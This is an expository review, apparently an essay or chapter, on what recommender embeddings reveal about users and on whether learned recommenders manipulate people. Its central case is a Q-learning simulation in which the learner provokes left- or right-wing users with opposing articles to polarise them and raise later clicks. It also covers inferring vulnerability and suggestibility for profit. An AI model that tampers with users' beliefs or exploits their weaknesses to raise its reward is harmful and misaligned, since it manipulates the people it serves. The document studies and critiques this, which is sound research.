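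Only 17 per cent of the users the model flags are vulnerable. No doctor would diagnose anyone on that evidence, but it is 3.5 times the base rate, and a business can make money from that. For example, a certain kind of post might earn an extra 5 cents when a vulnerable user sees it and lose half a cent with anyone else, because it irritates them. Showing it to 10 million users would lose $22,500, while showing it only to the 2.3 million flagged users would make $10,500.

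### Passing moods

To test whether a log reveals mood, researchers have to ask the same person about their mood repeatedly, because a model could score well across different people just by identifying those who are usually gloomy. The depression questionnaire in the phone study covers the previous two weeks, so it would barely register one bad afternoon.

Mood has some effect on behaviour. *MusicTwins* cites experimental work in which people's responses to music varied with their prior mood. A skipped song may therefore partly reflect the listener's mood, but it also reflects the song, and a general effect on responses doesn't establish how accurately anyone could infer mood from one evening's skips.

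How long the user model retains information also matters. *Memento* (2026) describes Meta's advertising system, which summarises each user's activity every day in embeddings of 64 to 256 numbers, drawn from about 40 sources, and can use 365 days of them. One day's bad mood could affect that record. To save space, the engineers combine the daily embeddings into seven-day blocks, a length they chose by checking how similar the embeddings for different days were. Averaging over a week preserves lasting interests but blurs a passing mood. The system also uses a real-time embedding of the user, so the current mood might still have an effect while it lasts.

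### User beliefs

Political preference is the closest these studies come to user beliefs. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that language models could reliably identify forum users' political alignment from their posts, including posts that were not explicitly political. The models relied on users' own words, which a log of clicks and watch times does not contain.

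Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, inferred personal traits from the advertisements people were shown, without using any data on their behaviour. A browser plug-in had recorded 435,314 advertisements that Facebook showed to 891 Australian volunteers. A language model described each advertisement, summarised what each browsing session suggested about the person, and combined the summaries into a profile. When checked against a questionnaire, the profiles had the right gender for 76 per cent of the volunteers, the right age bracket (out of seven) for 41 per cent, and the right party preference (out of five options) for 42 per cent. The model picked the exact income bracket (out of twelve) no more often than chance, but its guesses were off by 2.7 brackets on average, against 4.1 for random draws from national figures, so the advertisements carried a rough signal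 of income.

Guessing party preference at random, in proportion to national figures, would have been right 20 per cent of the time. But the volunteers were not representative of the nation. Only about 3 per cent of them preferred the most popular choice nationally, so always guessing the group's own most popular party might easily have beaten 20 per cent. On macro F1, which gives little credit for always naming the most common party, the model scored 0.26 and the random guesses 0.16, a real but modest improvement.

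The result matters here because the platform's system selects the advertisements each person sees. If those advertisements indicate how someone votes, something related to voting influenced the selection. It could have been age, education or postcode, and advertisers also choose their audiences.

Party preference is also very different from a particular belief. Voters for the same party disagree, for example, about whether flying is dangerous. To test whether histories reveal such a belief, a study would have to ask people about it and then try to predict their answers from their histories. Preferably, it would compare people with similar interests, because otherwise the model could be detecting an interest in aircraft instead of the belief.

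### Trust and susceptibility

Susceptibility is harder still, because measuring it even once takes an experiment. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025) reports one that used music. Thirty people rated a set of songs. About three months later, they heard excerpts from their highest- and lowest-rated songs, each after an on-screen prediction that they would like or dislike it. The predictions came from three supposed recommenders, which were right 80, 50 and 20 per cent of the time. Participants weren't told these rates, but their trust ratings for each system reflected its accuracy from the first ten songs on.

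The messages changed how much people enjoyed the music. Telling people they would dislike a song they had previously liked lowered their rating by 0.78 points on a nine-point scale, and telling them they would like a song they had disliked raised it by 0.55 points.

Trust made less difference than the messages themselves. When the researchers compared ratings of the same songs, "dislike" messages from the most accurate system lowered the ratings by 0.26 points more than "dislike" messages from the least accurate one. Trust made no detectable difference to the effect of "like" messages. The difference for "dislike" messages appeared only after the researchers adjusted each song's rating for how people rated it under the 50 per cent system, and their first analysis had found no influence of accuracy. With 28 people in the analysis, the result is only suggestive. A model of people's learning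 also indicated that they came to expect better songs after "dislike" messages from the least accurate system, so they were treating those messages as evidence of the opposite rather than ignoring them.

The researchers also measured pupil size and recorded brain waves through electrodes on the scalp (EEG). A streaming service has neither kind of data, but it would have records of which messages it had shown and what the person then played, with skips and thumbs-up in place of ratings. It would also have records of how often its predictions had come true for each listener, which determined trust in this experiment. The service could therefore roughly estimate who trusts it.

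Cheung and colleagues pooled all participants' data and looked for average differences between the three systems, so despite its title, the study does not infer any one person's trust. To find out how suggestible one listener is, a service would have to vary the messages at random and compare that listener's responses. If the listener's ratings of similar songs typically varied by two points, the service could use 60 songs with each message to measure the effect to within about 0.7 points either way. That margin of error is nearly as large as the average effect, and differences in suggestibility between listeners may well be smaller.

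### What production embeddings are trained on

Most of these researchers worked with a few hundred or a few thousand people and a simple model. Platforms keep much longer records. According to *USDB* (2026), ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, stores the time, item, category and engagement signals for every interaction, and one user's history can run to tens of thousands of entries. The music recommender in the *Sona Technical Report* (2026) represents each past event as a combination of the track, the context of the request and the listener's response.

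Companies use the embeddings made from these records commercially. On Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, *SequenceO1* (2026) compresses up to 100,000 past events into a fixed-length summary, and the model learns from whether people finished, clicked or skipped the videos it scored. *PinFM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Pinterest model with more than 20 billion parameters that is trained on general user activity, then adapted to particular applications, and serves over half a billion people. Instagram's DV365 merges information from several domains into one embedding. None of these models is trained to predict a trait or a mood. As the previous section explained, such training keeps whatever helps to predict the recorded events.

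Longer histories help. In *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026), a new model improved click predictions by 18.2 per cent for registered users, who had about 1,200 past events each, and by 13.3 per cent for anonymous devices, which had about 550, though the two groups may also differ in other ways. *Make It Long, Keep It Fast* (2025) reports a month-long trial of a long-history model on Douyin. People stayed on the app longer and finished more videos, and the gains were largest among those who had not been very active. The extra history evidently contained something useful about these users, but the results don't show whether it was a forgotten hobby or a weakness for cliffhangers, since either would raise both measures.

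LinkedIn has tried modeling users in text that people can read. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write a short description of each member. A larger model predicts from the description alone which jobs the member will apply for, and the first model is rewarded when the prediction is right. The descriptions kept getting longer at first, because extra length raised the reward whether or not it was informative, so the engineers added a penalty that held them to about 150 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). An auditor could search these descriptions for the word "desperate", but with an ordinary embedding would first have to work out what the numbers mean.

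### Finding readable directions in an embedding

The sparse autoencoder is the main new tool for reading information out of user embeddings. It is based on the assumption that an embedding is a sum of a few simple patterns, such as 0.7 times "dog lover" plus 0.3 times "new parent". Each pattern is a direction in the embedding space. If there are more patterns than coordinates, the directions have to overlap, so no single coordinate has a meaning of its own. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each user's embedding from them, with a penalty for using many at once.

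In the Amazon study *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) checked whether this recovers real patterns. They invented 75 types of shopper, had a language model write purchase histories for 100,000 artificial customers, each a mix of two to six types, and trained a transformer recommender on the histories. The autoencoder recovered the directions of 73 of the 75 types from the recommender's embeddings. It was less exact about how much of each type a given customer contained.

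They then studied 5,027 real American shoppers who had shared 1.8 million purchases and answered a survey about events in their lives. They built embeddings of 128 numbers from counts of what people bought and trained an autoencoder with 512 directions on them. For each direction, a language model generated a name from the purchase histories of shoppers who scored high on it. Anyone could then type a description such as "new parent", and the system would rank shoppers by their scores on the matching directions.

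Nobody had given the system any examples of new parents or of people who had moved house, yet these people were 5.3 times as common at the top of its rankings as in the whole sample (averaged over the two events). The AUROC was only 0.715, but as in the base-rate example, a ranking that is mediocre overall can still be very useful at the top. Kozaczuk and colleagues warn that the method makes sensitive facts easier to infer, and that anybody with the embeddings and some of the histories could use it.

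A new baby directly changes what a household buys, but a belief or a weakness may not lead to such an obvious purchase. Naming adds to the difficulty, because the language model names each direction from product categories or film titles, and the search leaves out directions with low-confidence names. A direction for "buys on impulse when upset" might be named something like "late-night gadgets" or left out altogether. In a further test, on two transformer recommenders trained on film ratings, the researchers did find directions that tracked how intensely people used the service rather than what they liked. They set these directions apart before searching for audiences, but an auditor looking for compulsive use might well start with them.

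The usefulness of autoencoders is also disputed. Kozaczuk and colleagues cite work on language models in which autoencoders whose dictionary directions were frozen at random did as well as fully trained ones, which suggests that a plausible-looking direction may mean little. In their own tests on artificial shoppers, the trained version did clearly better except when the dictionary was much larger than the embedding. They did not repeat this comparison on the real data.

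*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) applies the technique to an older type of recommender, and argues that the usual methods can explain a single recommendation but not what the embedding space as a whole encodes. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) uses it to study why recommenders favour popular items. In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, Vančura and Alves (2026) build in the sparseness from the start. They could make a recommender's embeddings ten times smaller and partly readable with no loss of accuracy.

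Directions that can be read from user embeddings may also reflect the platform more than the person. In data from the video app Kuaishou, *Fairness Begins with State* found that user states clustered by the popularity of the videos in a user's history, while different interests were mixed together. A probe on such an embedding could partly be detecting what the app had been promoting when the user joined.

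### Taking an attribute out again

If a probe can predict a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from an embedding, an engineer may want to remove that information. Adversarial training attempts this with two networks. One is trained to predict the attribute from the embedding. The other produces the embedding and is trained to predict clicks as before, but with an added penalty whenever the first network predicts the attribute correctly.

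This method requires labels for training the guesser, so nobody can remove gullibility without first measuring it in thousands of users. It also defeats only that guesser, and a more powerful one might still find traces. If the attribute helps predict clicks, removing it makes those predictions less accurate, and the engineer has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

Deleting the obvious clues is even less reliable. Cecconello and colleagues tried to protect Spotify users by removing the audio features that Spotify calculates, such as danceability and tempo. Their models still predicted personal attributes almost as well, presumably because genres and artists carry much of the same information. Adding one decoy playlist to each account worked better, lowering the models' scores by about 10 per cent on average, but the researchers chose the decoys with full knowledge of the target model.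 Kozaczuk and colleagues suggest deleting the sensitive directions that their autoencoder finds, but did not test this.

### Why a successful probe does not show use

An embedding can contain information that never affects the recommendations. In the earlier example, the user was at (3, 1) and the post at (2, 0). If every post in the catalogue has 0 as its second number, the user's second number never affects a score. That number could measure anxiety perfectly, and a probe could read it without error, but it wouldn't change the recommendations. Unused information is likely when several systems share an embedding. An embedding used for the feed, advertisements and search has to contain the information required for all three, and each may use little of it.

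A failed probe is also weak evidence that an embedding lacks the information. A linear probe on an embedding of 256 numbers has more weights than the TikTok study had participants (107), so it could fit those people perfectly by chance and still miss a real pattern in anyone else.

An auditor with access to the system could directly test whether the ranker uses the supposed anxiety direction by moving a user's embedding along it and ranking the same candidate posts again. If the order doesn't change, the ranker is not using that direction for this user. Balcells and colleagues did something similar when they replaced the state estimates inside language models. Kozaczuk and colleagues mention two other teams that use sparse autoencoders to steer recommendations, so the technique exists for recommenders too.

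Even if the order changes, the direction may reflect a topic rather than anxiety, since anxious people may watch more medical videos. The auditor could check this by comparing users who watch the same topics but have different questionnaire scores. A ranker that does respond to anxiety might be showing anxious people calmer posts because they stay longer when they feel better. The response would count as exploitation only if it benefited from the anxiety itself.

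## A table-based learner that polarises simulated users

Simulations are the easiest place to study whether a learned policy will exploit something hidden about its users, because the researchers program the users and can see everything about them. Kasirzadeh and Evans, whose story of Alice and Bob introduced the hidden variable θ, built a simulation in which a table-based learner recommends political articles to artificial users. The learner came to show left-wing users right-wing articles that they rarely clicked on, because this made them click more often on left-wing articles later.

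### The route from a recommendation to its reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans start with a causal influence diagram, a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects. Squares stand for decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, a system has this incentive on a variable *X* if its decision can change the reward by way of *X*. More exactly, there must be a decision *d* for which every optimal policy satisfies

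$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid o]$$

Here *o* is the information available at the time of the decision and *U* is the reward. The subscripted *U* is what the reward would be if *X* took the value it would have after decision *d* but the actual decision stayed the same. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through *X* to the reward.

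In the diagram of a news recommender, the recommendation affects the reward along two paths. The first, which the designers intend, runs through the record of clicks. The second runs through the user's interests at the next step, which affect the clicks that follow and therefore the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that no practical redesign of the record removes this second path, because a reinforcement learner needs a record of recent clicks to plan ahead.

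The theorem shows only that some set of numbers attached to the diagram's arrows would create the incentive, and Everitt and colleagues point out that the diagram cannot show how strong an incentive is. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore call user tampering "learnable" only if pushing θ in some direction would raise the expected reward, and they use the counterfactual comparison described earlier to decide whether a trained policy tampers. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that its definition of intention shares graphical criteria with the control incentive, so the chain of arrows is necessary for both but proves neither.

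Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that a media recommender built only with reinforcement learning is either unsafe or almost certainly unviable as a business, since making it safe would mean giving up rewards based on engagement. The diagram doesn't support a conclusion this strong, which treats everything learnable as unsafe. Everitt and colleagues also describe a way to keep clicks in the objective. The system is rewarded for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, so changing the user doesn't increase its reward. This is difficult because the model must predict what the user would have clicked on before any influence, but a platform's logs come from people its recommendations have already influenced.

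### Three sources, five users and one rule

In the simulation, a session consists of 30 recommendations. Each time, the program picks an article from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and it earns 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.999, so a click at the end of the session counts for about 97 per cent of one at the start. A simulated user is just three click probabilities:

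| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, the probability that this user clicks on left-wing articles goes up. The program multiplies it by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, or 1.055 on average. The mirror image applies to right-wing users, and centrists never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans stopped the probabilities at 0.75, a limit they call arbitrary, because users who click on every article from their own side seemed unrealistic. (The general formula in their appendix has a limit of 1.)

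The rule is crude in other ways too. An opposing article polarises even a user who ignores it, the effect never fades, and users never get annoyed and leave. "Polarised" means only that the user clicks more on one side's articles, and the simulation doesn't represent users' beliefs. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, in which seeing posts from the other side could make people more partisan. They say they wanted only to include an effect that a learner might discover, not to reproduce this one accurately, so the simulation is evidence about learning algorithms rather than readers.

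The learner is not given these probabilities, the user's politics or the polarisation rule. Its state consists of six counts, which record how many articles from each source it has recommended so far and how many of those the user clicked on. The result therefore does not depend on giving the system access to users' opinions.

### Profiling, provoking and cashing in

The algorithm is Q-learning. It keeps a table with an entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every state *s* and recommendation *a*, which estimates the clicks still to come if the program recommends *a* now and makes the best choices afterwards. After each recommendation it updates one entry:

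$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The reward is *r*, the next state is *s′*, and α sets how far each update moves the estimate. The new estimate combines the old one with the reward just received and the value of the best option in the next state. Over many sessions, credit for a click moves back through the table one state at a time, until it reaches an article that the program recommended ten or fifteen steps earlier.

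Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the table on sessions with users picked at random from the five, then ran 10,000 test sessions with each user. With left-wing users, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the session recommending centrist and left-wing articles, and the responses distinguished these users from the others. For roughly the next quarter, it recommended mostly right-wing articles, which left-wing users click on only a tenth of the time. In the second half, it recommended mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on far more often than at the start. The program followed the same pattern with right-wing users, with left and right swapped. Repeating the training produced essentially the same policy each time.

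There was no provocation phase for the centrist, and the program recommended articles roughly in proportion to this user's initial preferences. During training, click records typical of centrists had never led to a later rise in clicks, so the table contained no high values for opposing articles in those states. Kasirzadeh and Evans take the behaviour as a sign that the program had recognised that it could not influence this user, but the table's values are enough to explain it.

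The same three phases appeared with users that were not part of the training. These new users included an "extremely left" user with probabilities of 0.50, 0.05 and 0.05, a "left anti-centrist" with 0.35, 0.05 and 0.20, and their right-wing counterparts. A table cannot extend what it has learned to a state it has never visited, but the new users produced click counts that the training users had often produced too.

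For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple baseline policy by hand. It recommends at random for the first third of the session and then always picks the source with the highest click rate so far. It got about as much reward as the learned policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the learner kept arriving at the harmful policy although a nearly harmless one performed about as well.

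### When an opposing article repays its cost

The numbers in the simulation are simple enough to calculate why the policies came out so close. For the strong left user, a right-wing article in place of a left-wing one costs 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 expected clicks. In return, it raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing article by 5.5 per cent of 0.40, or 0.022. It pays for itself if at least 14 left-wing articles follow, because 0.30 / 0.022 is 13.6. In general, if *c* is the click probability for the user's own side and *d* the probability for the opposing side, the number of later articles must exceed

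$$\frac{c-d}{0.055\,c}$$

For the moderate left user the answer is 13. For the left anti-centrist it is only 8, because that user clicks on a fifth of right-wing articles, so the program loses few clicks by recommending them. Each opposing article also increases the expected loss from recommending another, because the user has become more likely to click on a left-wing article instead.

If it were known from the start that the user was a strong left user, and the factor were always exactly 1.055, the best plan would be to show 11 right-wing articles followed by 19 left-wing ones. This would get 14.8 clicks on average, compared with 12 from left-wing articles alone. But the learner has to identify the type of user first. Suppose it uses seven articles for this, four left-wing and three centrist, which produce 1.9 clicks. The best plan for the remaining 23 is to show seven or eight right-wing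 articles and then left-wing ones to the end. Those right-wing articles would take up about a quarter of the session, which is also the share the trained program spent on provocation.

This plan brings the total to 11.9 clicks. Without any provocation after the same seven articles, the total would be 11.1, so tampering gains less than one click per session, or about 7 per cent. The baseline also provokes users by chance, because its ten random recommendations include three or four right-wing articles on average, which raise the left-wing click probability to about 0.48. If it then always picked the correct source, it would get about 11.7 clicks. The learned policy's small lead over the baseline is consistent with a real but weak incentive, and suggests that a platform in this simulated world would lose few clicks by forbidding the tampering.

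The incentive depends heavily on the discount factor. If it were 0.9 instead of 0.999, all the later articles together would count for at most nine, and nine times 0.022 is less than the 0.30 lost by showing an opposing article. The program would then have no incentive to polarise the strong left user, however long the session lasted.

### Why the table fits, and why a larger one would not

To count the states, replace the six counts with an equivalent six: for each source, the articles the user clicked on and the ones the user ignored. These are six whole numbers that add up to at most 30, and the number of ways to choose them is "36 choose 6":

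$$\binom{36}{6} = 1{,}947{,}792$$

The session is still running in 1,623,160 of these states, and the program has three options in each, so the table needs about 4.9 million entries. At eight bytes each, they take up about 40 megabytes.

The table is this small only because the counts leave out the order of events. Each recommendation has six possible outcomes (three sources, with or without a click), so there are 6³⁰, or about 2 × 10²³, different complete sessions.

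Even with counts, the number of states soon becomes unmanageable. With ten sources and 100 recommendations, there are 20 numbers adding up to at most 100, which gives "120 choose 20", or about 3 × 10²², states. A program that visited a billion states per second would need more than 900,000 years to visit each one once, and Q-learning has to visit each state many times. A real platform's catalogue is far larger than ten sources, so a system of realistic size needs function approximation, as Kasirzadeh and Evans say of industrial recommenders.

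### What the program did not have to infer

The learner had to work out which side a user was on, and the simulation made this easy. One click on a left-wing article multiplies the odds that the user is strong left rather than strong right by 4 (0.40/0.10). In the earlier example of susceptible and steady users, a click multiplied the odds by 1.33. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 therefore takes about ten impressions of left-wing articles, instead of the 130 impressions needed in that example.

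The program did not have to infer anyone's susceptibility separately, because users' politics determines their expected response to provocation. All left-wing and right-wing users follow the same polarisation rule, with the same average factor, and centrists are immune.

Real people presumably differ more. Imagine two strong left users, one with a factor of 1.10 and the other with 1.01. If a system shows the first user an opposing article, it makes up for the lost clicks after 8 later articles. With the second user this takes more than 75, so it never happens in a session of 30. At the start, the system couldn't tell the two apart from their click records. After eight right-wing articles, the first user would click on 75 per cent of left-wing articles and the second on 43 per cent. The system could soon notice this difference, but by then it would have polarised the first user and wasted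 eight recommendations on the second. The simulation doesn't show whether a learner would discover a policy that tests for susceptibility in this way.

### Does the convergence guarantee apply?

Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a table because Q-learning with a table provably converges towards the optimal policy. The standard proof requires the program to keep trying every action in every state. It also requires the Markov property, which means the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action.

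Without polarisation, the six counts would have this property, just as two counts were a sufficient summary in the earlier example. Polarisation, which makes tampering possible, also breaks the assumption behind the guarantee, because the order of the articles then matters. Suppose a user who was initially equally likely to be strong left or moderate left has clicked on three of six left-wing articles and none of eight right-wing ones. If the left-wing articles came first, the user clicked on half of them before any polarisation, which favours strong left by about 1.5 to 1. If they came last, the eight right-wing articles had already raised the click rates, and the same record slightly favours moderate left. The probability of a click on the next left-wing article is 0.55 in the first case and 0.53 in the second, but the table has only one entry for both.

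*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (partially observable Markov decision processes; 2024) confirms that the standard proof does not directly apply when the learner's state lacks the Markov property. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that Q-learning still converges to the right values under a weaker condition, namely that all histories leading to the same state have the same optimal values. The six counts also fail this condition, but only slightly in the example.

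The learner's table may still converge. Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, prove that the table converges without the Markov property if the program keeps returning to every state-action pair and, for each pair, the average reward and the frequencies of the next states approach fixed values. That is plausible here if the program's way of exploring also stabilises, because every session starts afresh with a random user.

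Q-learning can converge without finding the best policy. Its limit is the solution to an averaged problem, in which each entry blends all the orders of events that exploration happened to produce. According to *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024), the step-by-step calculation that Q-learning imitates cannot in general find the best policy for such a state. The best policy may even involve chance. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, included policies that choose at random in their search for this kind of problem, whereas a Q-table simply picks the option with the highest value. Q-learning also produces one fixed rule for every time step, but this drawback does no harm here because the counts add up to the number of articles so far, so the rule can depend on time.

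The gap in the proof does not undermine the main finding, because Kasirzadeh and Evans observed the program provoking users over several rounds of training. The provocation phase was also about as long as it should be according to the break-even calculation. The researchers would have needed the guarantee only if the program had not provoked users and they had wanted to conclude that tampering was not worthwhile.

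### The case against using a neural network

They also give this as their reason for avoiding deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. They wanted to test whether tampering could beat the alternatives, and a network might have settled on a good, safe policy even when tampering would have earned more reward. A safe result could then have meant either that the incentive to tamper was missing or that the network had failed to find it.

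Using a table makes sense as an experimental choice, but it limits what we can conclude about deployed systems. Kasirzadeh and Evans designed the learner to imitate the deep Q-learning recommenders in recent news research, and they described users by counts partly because a neural network could use the same input. But they chose the table for its supposed reliability in finding the best policy, which they do not expect a network to share. The simulation shows that, given a small enough problem and enough training, a learner will find even a gain of less than one click per session. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest repeating the experiment with deep Q-learning.

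## How approximation changes the search for long-term influence

Real platforms have to use the kind of function approximation that Kasirzadeh and Evans avoided. There are theoretical reasons to expect approximation to hide long-term influence from a learner, and others to expect it to expose that influence. Both can be right because they mostly concern different kinds of error.

### Chocolate and kale

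Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, describe a recommender with two sorts of item. "Choc" is immediately engaging but makes people less satisfied with the service over time. The researchers have manipulative, provocative or distracting content in mind. "Kale" engages people less but builds up their satisfaction. The model keeps a running total *p* of what the user has been shown:

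$$p_{t+1} = \begin{cases}\beta p_t + 1 & \text{after Kale}\\ \beta p_t - 1 & \text{after Choc}\end{cases}$$

Because β is less than 1, older recommendations gradually fade. Satisfaction *s* follows an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and engagement *g* with item *a* varies at random around an average that depends on satisfaction:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau p}}, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(s\,\mu_a,\ \sigma_a^2)$$

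In the experiments, β is 0.9, τ is 0.25, μ is 8 for Choc and 2 for Kale, and σ is 0.5 for both. The recommender observes engagement but not satisfaction.

A new user with *p* at 0 has a satisfaction of 0.5, so Choc produces 4 units of engagement on average and Kale produces 1. Showing only Choc eventually lowers satisfaction to about 0.08 and engagement to 0.6 per recommendation. Showing only Kale raises satisfaction to 0.92 and produces 1.85 per recommendation. Repeating the sequence Kale, Kale, Choc produces more than either, about 2.86 per recommendation, because the Kale keeps the user satisfied enough to respond strongly to the Choc.

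A single recommendation therefore has very little effect on long-term engagement, although the choice of diet has a large one. Suppose γ is 0.95, satisfaction is 0.5, and the system will continue with Kale, Kale, Choc whatever it shows now. Showing Kale now reduces immediate engagement by 3 units, and the extra satisfaction later brings back about 2.8. The two options differ by only 0.2, while the user's total future engagement is more than 50. The advantage is the difference in expected long-term reward between the best action and another action in the same state. Mladenov and colleagues found that Kale was the better choice at low satisfaction and Choc at high satisfaction, with a small advantage throughout.

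Mladenov and colleagues then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the satisfaction level that the learner received, and trained the learner ten times. The learner was a table that divided satisfaction into 50 ranges. Its estimated values for Choc and Kale became practically indistinguishable at all but the highest satisfaction levels, and the resulting policies were very poor. The learner failed because it had a poor estimate of the user's state, and a neural network with an equally imprecise user embedding would face the same problem.

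### How a small error in the summary can grow

A sufficient summary of a user's history preserves everything relevant to the future. Real summaries fall short of this, and François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017), in *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*, introduced a measure of how far. In the version that Mladenov and colleagues use, a summary φ(*H*) of the history *H* is ε-sufficient if

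$$\left| P(s \mid H) - P(s \mid \phi(H)) \right|_{TV} < \varepsilon$$

for every history. The subscript stands for total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. With ε at 0.01, the summary never misjudges the chance that a user is, say, in a bad mood by more than one percentage point.

That sounds accurate enough for any practical purpose. But if the largest reward per step is *r*<sub>max</sub>, the total future reward can be as high as *r*<sub>max</sub>/(1 − γ), and misjudging the state with probability ε can distort an estimate of it by ε times that amount. The same mistake can recur at every later step, which contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ). The error in the estimated long-term value of an action can therefore reach

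$$\frac{\varepsilon\, r_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

If ε is 0.01, the maximum reward is 1 and γ is 0.99, this comes to 100. The highest possible total reward is also 100, so the bound covers the whole range of possible values and guarantees nothing. The bound on the reward the resulting policy could lose is even larger, at 2ε*r*<sub>max</sub>/(1 − γ)³, or 20,000.

A longer horizon increases the error bound, even as a share of the possible range. That share is ε/(1 − γ), which is 1 in this example but would be 100 if γ were 0.9999. Mladenov and colleagues estimate that a recommendation policy can influence a user's state over 10,000 to 100,000 steps, so a γ that high is plausible. Because the system may overrate one action and underrate the other, an advantage is safe from the error only if it is at least twice the bound. With γ at 0.99, protecting a one-click advantage would require an ε of at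 most 0.00005.

These are worst cases, however, and François-Lavet and colleagues call their own bounds loose. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, an older paper that appeared online in 2025, adds that a learner with badly wrong values may still have an excellent policy. If Kale is worth 52.2 and Choc 52.0, a system that estimates 80.2 and 80.0 has made large errors but still picks Kale. Errors can change the system's choice only if they affect the two actions differently, and the bound doesn't measure how often that happens with real users.

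Recent work has tightened the bounds for one kind of summary, a window of the last few recommendations and responses. In *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs*, Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2025) prove that the error shrinks exponentially as the window gets longer. Suppose each new response at least halves any disagreement between two estimates of the user's state. With γ at 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, their formula then limits the error to about 18 for a window of ten responses and 1.2 for a window of fourteen.

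The halving assumption requires the hidden state to keep changing at random, or new observations to outweigh the system's earlier estimate. A mood might meet this requirement, but a lasting trait does not, because last year's evidence about it is as good as today's. In the earlier example of susceptible and steady users, telling the two types apart took about 130 relevant impressions, so a window of fourteen would miss most of the difference. The new bound is therefore reassuring mainly about states like moods, which matter least for long-term influence.

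### Learning from its own estimates

Q-learning adds a difficulty because it updates each estimate partly from another estimate, which is called bootstrapping. In a neural network, correcting one estimate also shifts the estimates for similar states, which may include the one used as the target.

Approximation can make value estimates grow without limit, even in a tiny example with no rewards. State A always leads to state B, and a model with one adjustable number, *w*, estimates the value of A as *w* and the value of B as 2*w*. The correct value of *w* is zero. Suppose *w* starts at 1 and the model trains only on moves from A to B. With γ at 0.99, the target for A is 0.99 × 2, or 1.98, so the model raises *w*. This also raises the estimate for B, which makes the next target higher, and *w* keeps growing. Frequent training on B, where the reward is zero, could have prevented this.

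Kara (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, studied models that estimate values as weighted sums of fixed features when the recorded state leaves out relevant information. Estimating the value of one fixed policy still converges under suitable conditions. Q-learning, which must also find the best policy, generally has no such guarantee. One exception is when the features only sort states into non-overlapping groups, which makes the model a table again, with one value per group. Another is when the exploratory data cover the features well enough compared with what the learned policy would do.

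Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, give a more encouraging result for learners that act on a summary of history, such as the memory of a recurrent network. They show that Q-learning converges if its objective includes a regularisation term, such as a reward for keeping some randomness in the policy. However, the summary has to follow a fixed rule and take finitely many values, so the result does not cover a network that is still learning how to summarise. Where the learner converges also depends on the policy that collected the data. Two platforms with identical users and learning algorithms could end up with different policies, one of which exploits its users, because their old systems showed people different things.

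### When the log lacks the right sequence

A platform usually trains a new recommender on logs from an old one before deploying it to users. These logs may lack some recommendations altogether, as with the feed that narrowed to cooking videos. Even a log that contains every possible recommendation can lack the right sequence of them.

The tampering policy in the table-based simulation showed about seven opposing articles in a row. Suppose an older recommender shows left-wing users a right-wing article one time in twenty, independently each time. A run of seven would then occur about once in 1.3 billion attempts. A learner might still piece the strategy together from shorter sequences, but it would need a summary that includes how far each user has already shifted.

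In *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, Zhang and Jiang (2025) asked how much logged data it takes to estimate the reward of a new policy that reacts to a user's history. "Model-free" methods use the new policy's choices only on histories that occur in the log. Zhang and Jiang proved that no such method can guarantee a good estimate from an amount of data that grows only polynomially with session length and a few other quantities. In some of these settings, a method that fits a model of the environment and runs the policy inside it can succeed. For a recommender, this would mean building simulated users from the log.

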